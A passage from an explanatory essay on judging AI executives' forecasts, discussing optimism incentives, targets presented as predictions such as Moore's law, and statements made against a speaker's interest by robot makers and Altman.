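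They also benefit from sounding optimistic, because it attracts investors and engineers. The case of Anthropic's code suggests that this incentive can affect even statements about the present. Amodei could have looked up what share of his company's code AI was writing, but he gave an interviewer a figure that Redwood thought far too high. Redwood recommends giving spoken remarks little weight and relying more on precise statements in official documents. Anthropic's securities filing is one such document, and a company can face legal trouble for misleading investors.

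Leaders also often present a target as a forecast. A target can be useful even if its date is unlikely, because people organize their work around it. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip kept doubling at a steady rate. Chipmakers began to plan around it, and Gordon Moore said it had become "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy." OpenAI's research intern may have arrived on time for the same reason. But setting a target works best when the company controls everything it needs, and Musk couldn't make the software safe enough to drive alone just by ordering his engineers to hurry.

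Statements that go against a speaker's interest deserve more weight. In December 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that several makers of humanoid robots thought their own products were overhyped. By Brooks's account of the article, one founder compared today's humanoids to the Newton, Apple's failed handheld computer. Altman also spoke against his interest when he said that robots would not be on the streets until several years after a demonstration in 2027. He was hiring robotics engineers and preparing to sell shares in his company, so he had little to gain by making robots sound far away.
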